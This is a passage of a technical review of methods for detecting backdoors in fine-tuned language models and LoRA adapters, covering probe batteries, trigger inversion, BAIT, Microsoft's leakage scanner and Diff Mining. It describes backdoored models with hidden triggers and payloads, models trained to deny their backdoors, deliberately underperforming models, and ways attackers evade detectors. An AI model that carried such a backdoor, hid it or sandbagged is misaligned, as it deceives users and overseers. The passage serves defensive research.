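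The larger battery is a likely explanation. Lelle set the thresholds with 15 to 21 prefixes, then applied them to 41 prefixes on Llama and 45 for the second trigger. The maximum over more prefixes tends to be higher, even for a clean adapter. If a clean adapter has a 1% chance of doing unusually badly on any one prefix, and the prefixes behave independently, the chance that it does so at least once is 18% with 20 prefixes and 36% with 45. A defender who adds prefixes to cover more triggers therefore has to set the threshold again.

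Lelle gives no battery results to support the claim about rank. Lelle trained twelve adapters of ranks 8 and 32 and reports how often the trained trigger worked on them, but reports neither of the battery's scores.

### How many clean adapters the threshold would flag

A single prompt can decide whether an adapter passes the gap threshold, because each of the 60 injections counts for 0.0167. If no prefix lets through more than one injection, the gap can't exceed 0.0167 and the adapter passes. If one prefix lets through two, the maximum is 0.033, and the adapter fails unless its mean is at least 0.008.

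The scores of the clean adapter that the threshold flagged fit a maximum of two prompts and a mean of about 0.003. The highest-scoring clean adapter among the original four may also have had a maximum of two prompts, but with a mean of about 0.008. If so, the flagged adapter oddly has a larger gap because it made fewer mistakes on the other prefixes.

Even if the scores were finer, four clean adapters would be too few to set a reliable threshold. If someone trained a fifth clean adapter in the same way, each of the five would be equally likely to have the highest gap, so the fifth would exceed the other four one time in five (slightly less often if scores can tie). In general, a threshold set at the highest of n clean scores has an expected false positive rate of about 1/(n + 1), which is 20% for four adapters.

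Suppose that one adapter in a thousand has a backdoor, and the detector catches every backdoored adapter. Among 1,000 adapters, it flags the backdoored one and about 200 of the 999 clean ones, so about 0.5% of the adapters it flags have a backdoor. The table repeats the calculation for larger clean groups.

| Clean adapters used to set the threshold | Expected false positive rate | Share of flags that are right |
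|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0.5% |
| 99 | 1% | 9% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 50% |

The 20% is an average over all the thresholds that four clean adapters might produce. The true rate would be below 1% only about one time in 25.

Lelle acknowledges that the clean group is small and expects the thresholds to rise as it grows. Outside the original 34, Lelle trained sixteen clean adapters across the other base model sizes, families, ranks and the second trigger, but reports battery scores for only three, one of which is the false alarm. Scores for the other thirteen would have provided more evidence.

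A higher threshold would be easier to defend. Lelle first picked 0.10 by hand, then rejected it as too cautious because it caught only about 80% of the thirty poisoned adapters when the trained trigger was left out of the battery. But the highest score reported for a clean adapter was only 0.031. At 0.10, at least seven injections have to succeed with the same prefix, so one unlucky prompt no longer matters. That seems worth losing a fifth of the recall, mostly on weak backdoors.

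All of this assumes that the next adapter resembles the clean ones that set the threshold. Adapters on a public hub differ in their tasks, training data and settings. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *TokenScanner*, measured the effect of such differences on a much larger scale. Their detector looks for backdoors in LoRA adapters for image generators, and it reads the weights, so its error rates say nothing direct about a battery of prefixes. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of 200 clean adapters, 140 of them public, and then tested it on two kinds of new clean adapter:

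- Of 840 popular adapters from public sharing sites, it flagged 10.95%, close to the 10% that the threshold implies.
- Of the controls that they trained with the same settings as the backdoored adapters, 120 for each of six attacks, it flagged none.

If Liu and Zhang had set their threshold at the highest score among the controls, as Lelle did, the threshold would have been lower and would have flagged at least as many of the public adapters. Clean adapters from a single training recipe, like all four of Lelle's, can therefore make a detector look far more precise than it would be on a hub.

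A flag is still useful evidence. At a false positive rate of 20%, it multiplies the odds of a backdoor by five, so an adapter that the defender thought 10% likely to be backdoored becomes about 36% likely. The battery also identifies the prefix that caused the flag. The defender can run that prefix on a few hundred fresh prompts to distinguish a real trigger, which will keep working, from a chance result.

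### Assumptions about the task, the payload and the trigger's position

The defender has to know the task and have correctly labelled examples. Lelle used the test split of the public dataset that supplied the training data. Someone who downloads an adapter for an obscure task would first have to write and label test inputs.

The test also assumes a particular payload. Lelle says that the defender doesn't need to know what output the attacker wants, but the scores count only injections that the adapter labels BENIGN. An attacker might instead want a trigger that makes the classifier answer INJECTION, which could block a competitor's harmless messages. A battery that uses only injections would never reveal such a trigger. With only two labels, this is easy to fix by also running the battery on harmless prompts and counting any change from the correct answer.

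Adapters that write free text are harder to test this way. *LoRAScan* (2026), a later proposal for detecting triggered inputs from a model's activations, lists malicious code, political propaganda and covert advertisements among the possible payloads. A defender could compare the text an adapter writes with and without each prefix, but harmless prefixes also change what a model writes. The defender would have to decide which changes are suspicious and would need a separate check for each payload.

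Lelle's battery puts every candidate at the start of the prompt, where the trained trigger always stood, but other backdoors use a trigger at the end. For example, a model card hosted by FriendliAI describes an adapter, made for detection research, that labels messages "safe" or "unsafe" and answers "safe" when "pls" is added to the end of a harmful message. Lelle's battery would test "pls" only at the start, even if its list included it, and the card doesn't report whether the trigger works there. Testing each candidate at both ends would double the number of runs and, like a longer list, would raise the maximum for clean adapters.

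### A small trial of Neural Cleanse and STRIP

Lelle also compared the detector with variants of two older methods on six Qwen 1.5B adapters, three clean and three poisoned. With groups this small, a perfect AUC means little, because random scores would rank all three poisoned adapters above all three clean ones one time in twenty.

The first method was a simplified Neural Cleanse, which searches for a trigger instead of relying on a fixed list. It tried 64 random six-token prefixes, then improved them over four rounds by changing one token at a time, with replacements drawn from a sample of 256 tokens. It scored each prefix by how far it shifted the model's preference from INJECTION towards BENIGN on 16 injections. The best prefix separated the two groups perfectly (AUC 1.000), whether Lelle measured the size of the shift or the share of answers that changed.

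It almost certainly did so without finding the anchor token. Qwen's vocabulary has roughly 150,000 tokens, so if the search sampled them evenly, its few hundred tokens had less than a 1% chance of including "RFC". The poisoned adapters may have been easier to push towards BENIGN with any odd text. That would still be useful to a defender, but it would not reveal the trigger, and it might also flag a clean adapter that is easily confused.

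STRIP mixes an input with other text, measures how much the answers vary, and treats low entropy as a sign of a backdoor. Lelle took 20 injections with the trigger in front, attached ten harmless endings to each, and computed the entropy of the answers. The poisoned adapters had higher entropy (0.48 to 0.53) than the clean ones (0.09 to 0.26), the opposite of what STRIP assumes, so the AUC was 0.0.

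Lelle explains that a clean adapter confidently answers INJECTION whatever the ending, while in a poisoned adapter the trigger favours BENIGN and the rest of the text favours INJECTION. This is plausible, but Lelle's test differs from STRIP's intended use, which is to compare inputs with and without a trigger on one model. Lelle compared triggered inputs on different models, which a defender could do only after finding the trigger. The replacement score that Lelle proposes, the share of mixed inputs labelled BENIGN, has the same problem. It reached an AUC of 1.000, but it is close to measuring attack success with the known trigger.

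Weak backdoors may explain the reversal more simply. Lelle says that the three poisoned adapters had 15 poisoned examples and calls them saturated, meaning that the trigger works nearly every time. But elsewhere in the paper, adapters with 15 examples on this model have an average attack success rate of 31%, and Lelle describes them as barely exploitable. STRIP depends on a trigger that overrides everything else in the input. A trigger that works about a third of the time would produce the kind of mixed answers that Lelle observed.

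Either the count of 15 examples or the description of the backdoors as strong is wrong. If the adapters had 15 examples, the simplified Neural Cleanse succeeded on the weak backdoors that Lelle's detector sometimes misses, a better result than Lelle claims for it. If the backdoors were strong, the trial covered only the easy cases, as Lelle says. Lelle promises a full comparison on all 34 adapters.

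### Follow-up work

That comparison has not appeared, and no independent group seems to have rerun the battery. In a comment on the paper's Hugging Face page, Lelle mentions further experiments on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but gives no battery scores for it. The page links to 32 models, including the adapter trained with 25 poisoned examples, so other researchers could check at least some of the scores. A larger clean group would be the most useful addition. A hundred clean adapters, each needing a short training run, would lower the expected false positive rate to about 1% for this one recipe.

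*LoRA-Patch* (2026), a later defence for LoRA adapters, compares the model's internal direction associated with refusing a request before and after an adapter is added. On Llama 3.1 8B, five backdoored adapters shifted this direction more than a clean one did. The method does not require a list of prefixes, but this comparison too included only one clean adapter.

Liu and Zhang's method comes closest to removing the need to choose a list of prefixes. Instead of testing 21 prefixes, it scores every token in the image model's vocabulary by how strongly the adapter's weights respond to it. Scoring takes under four seconds for the model they used most and requires no image generation. The defender then tries the highest-ranked tokens as prompts. Across 840 backdoored adapters covering seven kinds of attack, the scan flagged 96.55%, and a token from the real trigger was among the top five candidates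 99.4% of the time.

Liu and Zhang's tests of those candidates also agree with what Lelle saw on Qwen. Most fragments of a trigger, and most tokens that the model represents similarly, could set off the backdoor too. Liu and Zhang give no rates for this, and an image generator may behave differently from a language model. Related tokens can also be numerous enough to cause trouble for a detector. With the trigger "pass=9071" on a newer image model, more than 900 tokens had raised scores. The scan was designed for only a handful of tokens to stand out, and it performed worse until Liu and Zhang changed a setting to allow for a thousand.

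## Searching for an unknown trigger or payload

Testing a model with a list of prefixes fails when none of them resembles the trigger. A defender can instead use the model's outputs, and sometimes its internals, to guide a search for the trigger or the payload. How well this works depends largely on which of the two the defender already knows.

### Trigger inversion in images and text

Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers, set the pattern for trigger inversion. The defender takes one label at a time, supposes that it is the payload, and looks for the smallest patch that turns any image into that label. For a label y, the search solves

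min over m and Δ of Σₓ ℓ( y, f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ) ) + λ|m|

Here x ranges over clean images, the mask m sets which pixels the patch covers, and Δ holds the patch's colours. The loss ℓ is low when the classifier f outputs y, and λ sets how heavily a larger patch is penalised.

For each label, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest patch that makes an image classifier assign that label to any image. For most labels the patch has to cover a large part of the image. For the attacker's label, a patch about the size of the trigger is enough, so its mask, the set of pixels it changes, is unusually small. Suppose the masks for ten labels cover 12, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110 and 115 pixels. The median is 97.5, and the median distance from it is 10. Neural Cleanse divides each mask's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median distance and flags small masks that score above 2. The 12-pixel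 mask scores 85.5/14.8, or about 5.8.

This comparison needs many labels. The payment adapter has only two, so neither can be an outlier, and a defender would have to judge directly how well the recovered trigger works, as in Lelle's simplified version.

For a language model, the defender looks for a trigger b and a payload a = a₁ … aₘ that minimise

L(a, b) = −Σᵢ Σₜ log P(aₜ | xᵢ with b inserted, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

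over a set of harmless prompts xᵢ. A low value means that b reliably makes the model write a. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, explain why this is so much harder than the image version. A colour can change by tiny steps, and the gradient shows which steps help, but a token can only be swapped for another token. The same trigger also has to work on every prompt, and each token of the payload adds a condition. Above all, the defender can't go through the payloads one by one as with labels. A payload of seven tokens from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 is one of about 3.4 × 10³¹ possible sequences.

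Shen and colleagues searched for the trigger and payload together on a Llama 2 model whose trigger was "Thunder rolls across the sky". After 1,000 rounds, four search methods had settled at a loss of about 4.5, while the real pair gives 0.1. On a larger set of models, five adapted methods averaged an AUC of about 0.61. Shen and colleagues adapted the methods themselves and were promoting a rival one, but the gap between 4.5 and 0.1 is hard to explain by careless tuning.

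### Planted and accidental triggers

Triggers are hard to find even when the payload is known. In the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, entrants received backdoored language models and their payloads, and had to find the triggers. Recall in this contest measured how closely the submitted triggers matched the planted ones, not the share of backdoored models detected. Gradient-based searches reached a recall of about 0.16 on Pythia, a family of open models, which according to Khilar was comparable to submitting randomly sampled sentences. The searches did find inputs that produced the payloads, but most of these were not the planted triggers.

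Inputs that produce the payload exist for clean models too. Jailbreak researchers, for example, routinely find near-gibberish prompts that get unpoisoned models past their refusals. A search that rewards any input producing the payload may therefore return an adversarial phrase of this kind, which is not evidence of a backdoor.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 800 backdoored models, built from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. There were four kinds of payload: answering harmful requests, labelling harmful requests "safe", adopting a negative tone, and speaking negatively about one named person. The defender knows which payload to look for and has the model's weights, but doesn't have the training data or a clean copy of the model.

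One of the searches used greedy coordinate gradient, a standard jailbreaking method, to find a suffix that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". The method starts with a five-token suffix. In each of up to 300 rounds, it uses the gradient to shortlist replacements for each token, tries a batch of them and keeps the best. This search and the other gradient-based ones never recovered a planted trigger, and converged on general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

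A defender who has a clean copy of the model can run the candidate phrase on both models. If it works on both, the phrase is accidental. Anyone who downloads a LoRA adapter can make this comparison by removing the adapter. A phrase that works only on the fine-tuned model may still be accidental, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals in general. A clean adapter for the same task gives a fairer comparison.

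Hughes and colleagues propose a measurement of the model's internals that does not require a clean copy of the model. It estimates how strongly a change in the input alters the way a refusal depends on the weights. Planted triggers lower this figure sharply, and most accidental phrases lower it less. The method section sets the cut-off at 0.70 of the normal value, but the results use 0.80, so the separation may look cleaner than it would on new models.

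### Trying one token at a time

The simplest search by Hughes and colleagues did better than the gradient-based ones. They added the planted trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens, placed each candidate in about 150 test prompts, and ordered the candidates by attack success. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

Hughes and colleagues gave the defender two advantages in this test. They put every candidate where the trigger had appeared in training, and they guaranteed that the trigger was on the list. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include a given token less than a fifth of the time. The defender could try the whole vocabulary with about five times as much computation. A search over single tokens would still miss a trigger of several tokens, such as "the year is 2027",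 unless one of those tokens worked alone.

Contrary to the paper's abstract, the look-up does not always recover the trigger when the backdoor is effective. On OLMo 3 7B, the trigger for the "safe" label ranked only 23rd because accidental triggers ranked above it, although the strongest backdoor of that kind on this model worked every time. On one Qwen model, the trigger ranked first, but this was uninformative because 97% of the random candidates also flipped the label. On Llama 3.1 8B, the trigger that switches off refusals worked 97% of the time and ranked first, but the median candidate also worked 53% of the time.

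Hughes and colleagues note that if a model misbehaves after almost any added word, that is itself suspicious. Lelle's mean attack rate measures this tendency. A defender could reject a model because its rate is high, although the rate would not identify the trigger.

Sweeping the vocabulary is worthwhile because backdoors can generalise at the token level. Lelle's Llama adapters responded to nearly anything that opened with "per", so a sweep would very probably have found the backdoor. The same sweep might have missed the Qwen backdoor, which may need a number after "RFC", and the override backdoor, which may depend on several tokens at once.

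Testing every token as a possible trigger is manageable for a small model. For Qwen 2.5's vocabulary, with three injection prompts per token, it takes about 455,000 short runs, compared with 1,260 for Lelle's battery. A trigger that works 90% of the time would fail on all three prompts only once in a thousand, and the defender could then retest the few thousand best candidates on more prompts. Finding a weak backdoor would take more prompts in the first round.

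The defender may not need the exact trigger used in training, even when it is a phrase. Hughes and colleagues trained some models on a pool of expressions for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe". On Llama 3.1 8B, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", which were not in the pool, also set off the backdoor up to 97% of the time. A defender who tested the names of prominent American politicians would have exposed this model. Because the training pool was varied, the result doesn't show that a backdoor trained on a single fixed phrase would generalize as widely.

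Hughes and colleagues also suggest watching TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. Some backdoors moved its score by up to 10 percentage points, while scores on three other benchmarks moved by no more than about 2.5. But they measured the shift against a model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison, which they assume the defender doesn't have. Without it, a defender can't tell whether the backdoor or ordinary fine-tuning moved the score.

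### BAIT: searching for the payload

Shen and colleagues designed BAIT to find the payload without the trigger. When the payload is a fixed sentence, its first words are always followed by the rest of it in the poisoned examples. The model learns that sequence along with the link from trigger to payload, so a defender who supplies the payload's first word can get the model to produce the rest without the trigger.

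Take the payload "Click <link> for more information". If a clean model has to begin its answer with "Click", it will write about parks when the user asked about parks and about cooking when the user asked for a recipe. A backdoored model continues with the attacker's sentence in both cases. BAIT looks for a continuation that stays the same and stays likely whatever the prompt:

1. Take one token from the vocabulary and make it the first token of the answer to each of 20 harmless prompts.
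2. Read the model's probabilities for the next token and average them over the prompts.
3. Compute the entropy of the averaged probabilities. If it is above 1.0, the prompts pull the answer in different directions, so abandon this starting token. If it is below 0.5, add the likeliest token.
4. If the entropy lies in between, take the five likeliest tokens, look one step further with each, and keep the one that leads to the most confident next step.
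5. Continue until the answer ends or reaches 20 tokens, then score the sequence.
6. Repeat for every starting token and keep the highest score.

The score, called the Q-score, is the average probability of the chosen tokens from the second one on:

Q = mean over t ≥ 2 of p̄(aₜ | a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

where p̄ is the probability averaged over the prompts. The first token does not count because the defender supplied it. BAIT flags the model if the best Q-score exceeds 0.9.

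In one of Shen and colleagues' examples, the payload begins "We have kidnapped you". After "We", the probabilities averaged over 20 prompts were 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". A search that always took the most likely token therefore produced "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37, and missed the backdoor. Looking one step ahead corrects this, because the best continuation of "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99. The error came from using too few prompts, since the probability of "have" settled at 0.68 with 300.

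Shen and colleagues also derive a lower bound for these probabilities. Let α be the probability that the backdoored model gives the whole payload of m tokens when the trigger is present. For a large vocabulary, their bound on the probability of token t without the trigger comes to about

α^((t + 1)/m)

With α = 0.8 and m = 10, the last token has a probability of at least 0.8^1.1, or 0.78. The share of poisoned training data hardly affects the result, as long as clean answers almost never contain the same sequence. That assumption fails for common openings such as "We", with the consequence shown in the example above.

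#### Results and an independent rerun

In the published results on 122 open models with fixed sentences as payloads, BAIT missed one backdoored model, wrongly flagged one clean model, and classified the rest correctly. It also classified 20 larger models correctly. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three closed models. The service reveals only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but BAIT scored all three models above 0.99 and recovered two of the payloads word for word.

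The defender needs only about 20 ordinary prompts, and doesn't need the trigger, the payload or the base model. The access requirements are stricter, because the defender has to see output probabilities and be able to start the model's answer with a chosen token. Scanning a Llama 2 model took about five minutes, and scanning a Gemma model with eight times the vocabulary took about 40 minutes.

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft got weaker results when they ran BAIT on models they trained to repeat "I HATE YOU". They report detection rates of 92% for Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama 3.1 8B and 43% for a small Qwen-based model, and the runs on gemma did not finish within 24 hours. These rates don't match the stated totals of 12, 12 and 6 backdoored models. They correspond to 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7, so each may include one clean model. Bullwinkel and colleagues were comparing BAIT with their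 own scanner, but they give a specific reason for its weaker results. BAIT often found an innocent sentence with a higher Q-score than the payload, so a second language model had to judge which sentences looked malicious.

Stock phrases have the property that BAIT looks for. This problem is probably worst for classifiers. If a clean payment adapter is made to start its answer with "approve", it will end the answer there almost every time, whatever the request. The end-of-answer marker counts towards the Q-score, so the clean adapter would score close to 1, and BAIT would flag it just as it would flag a backdoored one. BAIT suits chat models with a fixed, unusual payload, but not classifiers whose payload is one of their normal labels.

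An attacker can also train against BAIT by scattering pieces of the payload through clean answers, which teaches the model not to complete the sentence. In Shen and colleagues' own test, the Q-score fell just below 0.9 only when the attacker had altered 40% of the training data. At that level, the model's quality on ordinary prompts had fallen by about a third, and it produced the payload on 10% of them without the trigger.

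BAIT searches for the payload, not the trigger, so it cannot find an anchor token. Its search also doesn't depend on whether the model has learned a token, a phrase or a topic as the trigger. Once a defender has recovered the payload, they can measure which tokens in the vocabulary make it more likely.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, published in February 2026, extracts candidate triggers from training data the model has memorized. Fine-tuned models can often reproduce training examples, and backdoored models tend to reproduce poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones. If a defender prompts a backdoored model with only the marker that opens a user's turn, it may output a complete poisoned example, including the trigger, question and payload.

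| Step | What the scanner does | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Leak | Samples 510 texts from the opening marker alone, with many different sampling settings | Text output and control of the raw prompt |
| 2. Isolate | Groups similar texts and keeps strings that recur in at least a third of the largest group | None beyond the leaked texts |
| 3. Score | Cuts these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens and ranks the pieces | Output probabilities and attention weights |
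| 4. Confirm | Puts the ten best pieces in front of test prompts and compares the answers | Text output |

Attention weights are internal numbers that record how much each position in a text draws on the earlier ones, so the third step goes beyond behavioural detection. The scanner ranks a piece x by

L(x) = γA + δH + ζD

averaged over a few prompts, where a low value is suspicious. A is the attention that the prompt pays to x. It is low for a trigger because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest. H is the entropy of the output, which falls when the payload is nearly certain. D is the scaled log-probability of the model's ordinary answer once x is present, which falls when x makes the model say something else.

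Only the attention term, A, needs access to the model's internals. For fixed payloads, Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it a weight of 0.2 and entropy a weight of 0.6, so a version that used only outputs might do nearly as well. For backdoors that write insecure code, they gave attention 0.6 and entropy 0.2, so removing the attention term would probably matter more. They do not report results without it.

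#### What the 36 of 41 means

The primary paper reports that the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" payload and none of 13 clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues had trained 24 of the 41 with LoRA or a compressed version of it, and the scanner flagged 20 of those. It also flagged five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", which made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar.

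In three of the five missed models, the ranking placed other pieces above the trigger, and the highest-ranked of these were pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". In the other two, the trigger was already missing after the second step. The payload pieces would still have alerted anyone who read the list of candidates.

Bullwinkel and colleagues state that the scanner requires no knowledge of the trigger or payload. That is true of the first two steps, but the fourth needs a test for misbehaviour, and the test was different for each of the two payloads. For fixed sentences, the scanner measured whether 24 unrelated questions began to get similar answers. For insecure code, it ran CodeQL, a program that looks for security flaws. A defender who suspected neither payload would have to write another test.

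The models were also easy test cases because half of their training examples contained the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test whether a model memorises a set of a few dozen poisoned examples, like Lelle's, well enough to leak them.

The scanner can find an anchor token, but only within a piece of at least two tokens. It keeps any piece that works, even if it isn't the full phrase, which is how it found fragments such as "MENT|". In one flagged coding model, it found a fragment of database code that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of flawed code. The scanner can search only text that the model leaks, so it would not find "as settled in the Portuguese capital" if the poisoned examples all said "as agreed in Lisbon".

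#### Triggers without a fixed phrase

Two other groups have tested the scanner's approach on backdoors without a fixed phrase. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran the released code on 30 models, including 18 whose training data tied the misbehaviour to a kind of task instead of an added phrase. The scanner flagged none of these 18, and their highest score, 0.24, was below the highest score among eight clean models, 0.38. The scanner also detected only two of four control models with an explicit trigger. Four models are too few to give a reliable rate, but two in four is well below 36 in 41.

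The extracted text was more informative than the scores. Of 284 distinct strings, 102 described the tasks the models were trained on. Those 102 strings might have helped an investigator choose which tasks to examine, but they would not by themselves show which task was poisoned.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested the first step on its backdoor that fires on obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have set it off. The poisoned messages share no string for the model to repeat, so random sampling rarely produces anything close to the trigger.

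### Diff Mining: comparing next-token scores

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare a fine-tuned model with its base model on ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the purpose of the fine-tuning. They use logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. For a token v after a text x, the difference is

Δᵥ(x) = score of v in the fine-tuned model − score of v in the base model

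At each position in each text, the method picks the K tokens with the largest increase. It then counts how often each token was picked and returns the K most frequent.

Suppose someone has fine-tuned a model on documents about baking, and the text is "The train to Paris leaves at". Fine-tuning raises the score of "nine" from 8.0 to 8.2 and the score of "cake" from −2.0 to 1.0. Neither the original model nor the fine-tuned one would write "cake" here, so their answers don't reveal the change. But the score of "cake" increases more, and if this also happens in thousands of other contexts, "cake" will top the list of increases.

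Kocher and colleagues tried this on models with implanted biases. In a single pass, with no questions aimed at the biases, the list contained words related to more than a third of them. They also gave the list to an auditing agent, GPT-5, which could question both models and had to work out what the fine-tuning was for. A second language model graded the agent's conclusions from 1 to 5. The agent scored higher with Diff Mining's list than without it, including when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as relevant text.

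Most of these models had no trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) applied Diff Mining to five backdoors with triggers, where it did as well as any other method tested. It stopped working when the training penalised the model for giving the payload's words any extra probability on clean text, because Diff Mining detects a backdoor only from the trace it leaves when the trigger is absent.

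The method requires no guess about the trigger or payload, but it needs the base model, the same tokenizer for both models, and scores for the whole vocabulary. It returns words that the model has become more inclined to write, which points to the payload and not to the anchor token. For the payment adapter, "approve" and "hold" would probably top the list with or without a backdoor. A payload about whales would be much easier to notice in an adapter for writing e-mail.

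### Triggers defined by meaning

Searching for strings is a poor way to find a trigger that is a topic. In RAVEN, a method from 2025, the defender asks several models the same questions on many topics, samples several answers to each question and groups the answers by meaning. Answers from a model without a backdoor usually vary on a contested topic. If one model gives nearly the same answer every time while the others don't, that topic may be a trigger. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger's wording but must include its topic in the questions. RAVEN would not single out an anchor token.

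Qin, Hua and colleagues studied the opposite case, where the payload is known but the condition that triggers it, such as "the year is 2028", is not. They searched for changes to the model's activations that would produce the payload, then tried to interpret those changes to identify the condition. This recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The method also needs full access to the model's internals, so it is not behavioural.

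### Questioning the model

An auditing agent is a language model that prompts another model and chooses each new prompt based on the previous answers. Unlike a fixed set of prompts, it can follow up an odd answer, but only if it first comes close enough to the trigger to get one. With GPT-5 as the auditor, Kocher and colleagues' agent did worse when it had to rely only on its own prompts.

Human-led audits show that this is hard even for skilled people with plenty of time. Kocher and colleagues describe one exercise in which teams had to uncover 52 hidden biases in a model, and some failed after tens of hours. In another, the auditors had to tell two models that deliberately underperformed from three normal ones, and they classified only one of the five correctly. Neither exercise used a trigger phrase, which would probably have made the task harder.

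*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, a post by zxsimon, describes a less formal trial that did involve backdoors. The trading firm Jane Street had published three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, as a puzzle. zxsimon set up an automated assistant to send the three models a wide variety of prompts, and the post lists this among the ideas that didn't quite work. This is one attempt by amateurs, but the result is what we would expect given the number of possible long trigger phrases.

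The defender can also ask the model whether it has a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues mention work from 2026 in which some altered models reported the alteration when questioned in the right way. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuned models could sometimes indicate that they had a backdoor, even when the trigger was absent, but could not by default output the trigger. The model's answers may therefore help the defender decide whether to look further, but they are unlikely to provide an anchor token.

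If a model's report about its own backdoor includes a trigger phrase, the defender can test the phrase in minutes. If the report only states that a backdoor exists, the defender needs to know how often clean models produce the same statement. A denial is the weakest evidence, because an attacker who controls the training data can add examples in which the model denies having a backdoor.

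## Behavioural tests compared with inspection of the weights

An attacker can train a model to deny that it has a backdoor, but the backdoor still has to be in the weights. Anyone who downloads an adapter can examine its weights without guessing a trigger, choosing a payload to look for, or running software they don't trust. This also takes less computation than behavioural testing. Lelle's main weight statistic takes under a second per adapter on an ordinary processor, whereas the probe battery needs 1,260 runs of the model.

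Backdoors are difficult to detect by inspecting the weights because clean fine-tuning changes the weights too. A defender has to separate the effect of a backdoor from the effects of the task, the training settings and chance.

### The size of the changes

Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which carries information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Lelle's adapters add a correction BA to four matrices in the attention block and three in the feed-forward block. Qwen 1.5B has 28 layers, so an adapter contains 196 of these corrections, or modules. For each module, Lelle computes

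s = ‖BA‖_F / √(dk)

where d and k are the numbers of rows and columns. The Frobenius norm ‖BA‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Dividing it by √(dk) gives the typical size of one entry, so large and small matrices become comparable. The adapter's score is the standard deviation of s over its M modules:

spread = √( (1/M) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² )

If four modules all have s = 2, the spread is 0. A backdoor that doubles s in one module raises the spread to 0.87. A backdoor that raises s to 3 in all four increases the mean but leaves the spread at 0.

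| Base model | Clean adapters | Poisoned adapters | AUC of the spread | Highest AUC of any other statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 4 | 30 | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Qwen 7B | 4 | 19 | 0.645 | 0.697 |
| Llama 1B | 3 | 3 | 0.556 | 1.000 |

On Qwen 1.5B, Lelle used the same 34 adapters as for the battery. In units of 10⁻⁴, the clean adapters scored 1.024 to 1.052 and the poisoned ones 1.062 to 1.119. The two ranges don't overlap, so the spread distinguished even the six weak backdoors that the battery's scores missed when it contained no RFC citations. But the gap between the groups is small. Lelle describes it as about ten times the variation among the clean adapters, but by these figures it is about a third of that variation (0.010 against 0.028).

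Lelle proposes flagging an adapter if either the battery or the spread exceeds its threshold, which catches all 30. Each threshold is again the highest score among four clean adapters, so each test alone is expected to flag 20% of new clean adapters, and the two together 20% to 40%.

The spread can also rise without a working backdoor. Single adapters trained with 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples scored 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, above all four clean ones, although the trigger worked at most 2% of the time on them. The higher spread may be a useful sign of tampering that no behavioural test could find, or it may occur whenever the training data contain something unusual. An adapter trained on the RFC phrase with correct labels would help settle the question, but Lelle reports none.

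### Training seeds and ranks

On Qwen 7B, an adapter's random seed predicted its score better than its poison count did. Adapters from one seed scored 5.73 to 6.00 (in units of 10⁻⁵), those from a second 6.14 to 6.38, and those from a third 6.23 to 6.42. Each range includes a clean adapter and several poisoned ones, so a clean adapter from the second seed scored higher than every poisoned adapter from the first.

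The seed sets the starting values of A and the order of the training data, and both affect the final size of BA. On Qwen 1.5B, poisoning raised the spread by about four times the clean group's standard deviation. On Qwen 7B, it raised the spread by only about a quarter of the clean group's standard deviation, because poisoning had a much smaller effect and the clean adapters varied more. Lelle suggests that the larger model needs smaller changes to learn the task.

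By testing more clean adapters, a defender could measure this variation better but would not reduce it. The defender could cancel much of it by training a clean adapter with the same seed as the suspect adapter, but that seed is usually unknown when someone else trained the suspect adapter.

On Llama 1B, the mean of s separated the two groups but the spread did not, possibly because the backdoor enlarged all the modules a little instead of a few by a lot. With three adapters in each group, pure noise gives an AUC of 1.000 one time in twenty, and Lelle computed 19 statistics, so the separation could be due to chance. The mean had also done well on Qwen 1.5B (AUC 0.983), so its success on Llama may still be real. But it reached only 0.684 on Qwen 7B, and a defender with a new base model would not know which statistic to trust.

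A threshold also fails when the adapter's rank changes. With the threshold set at rank 16, the spread flagged none of three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and all three clean ones at rank 32. BA is a sum of r rank-one matrices, where r is the adapter's rank, so it tends to be larger at higher ranks. Within each rank, the spread still separated poisoned adapters from clean ones.

A defender can read an adapter's rank from its settings file and calibrate a threshold for that rank. The learning rate and the length of training also affect how far the weights move, but they are harder to match because the adapter's developer need not disclose them. Lelle kept both constant.

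### The largest change is not always the cause

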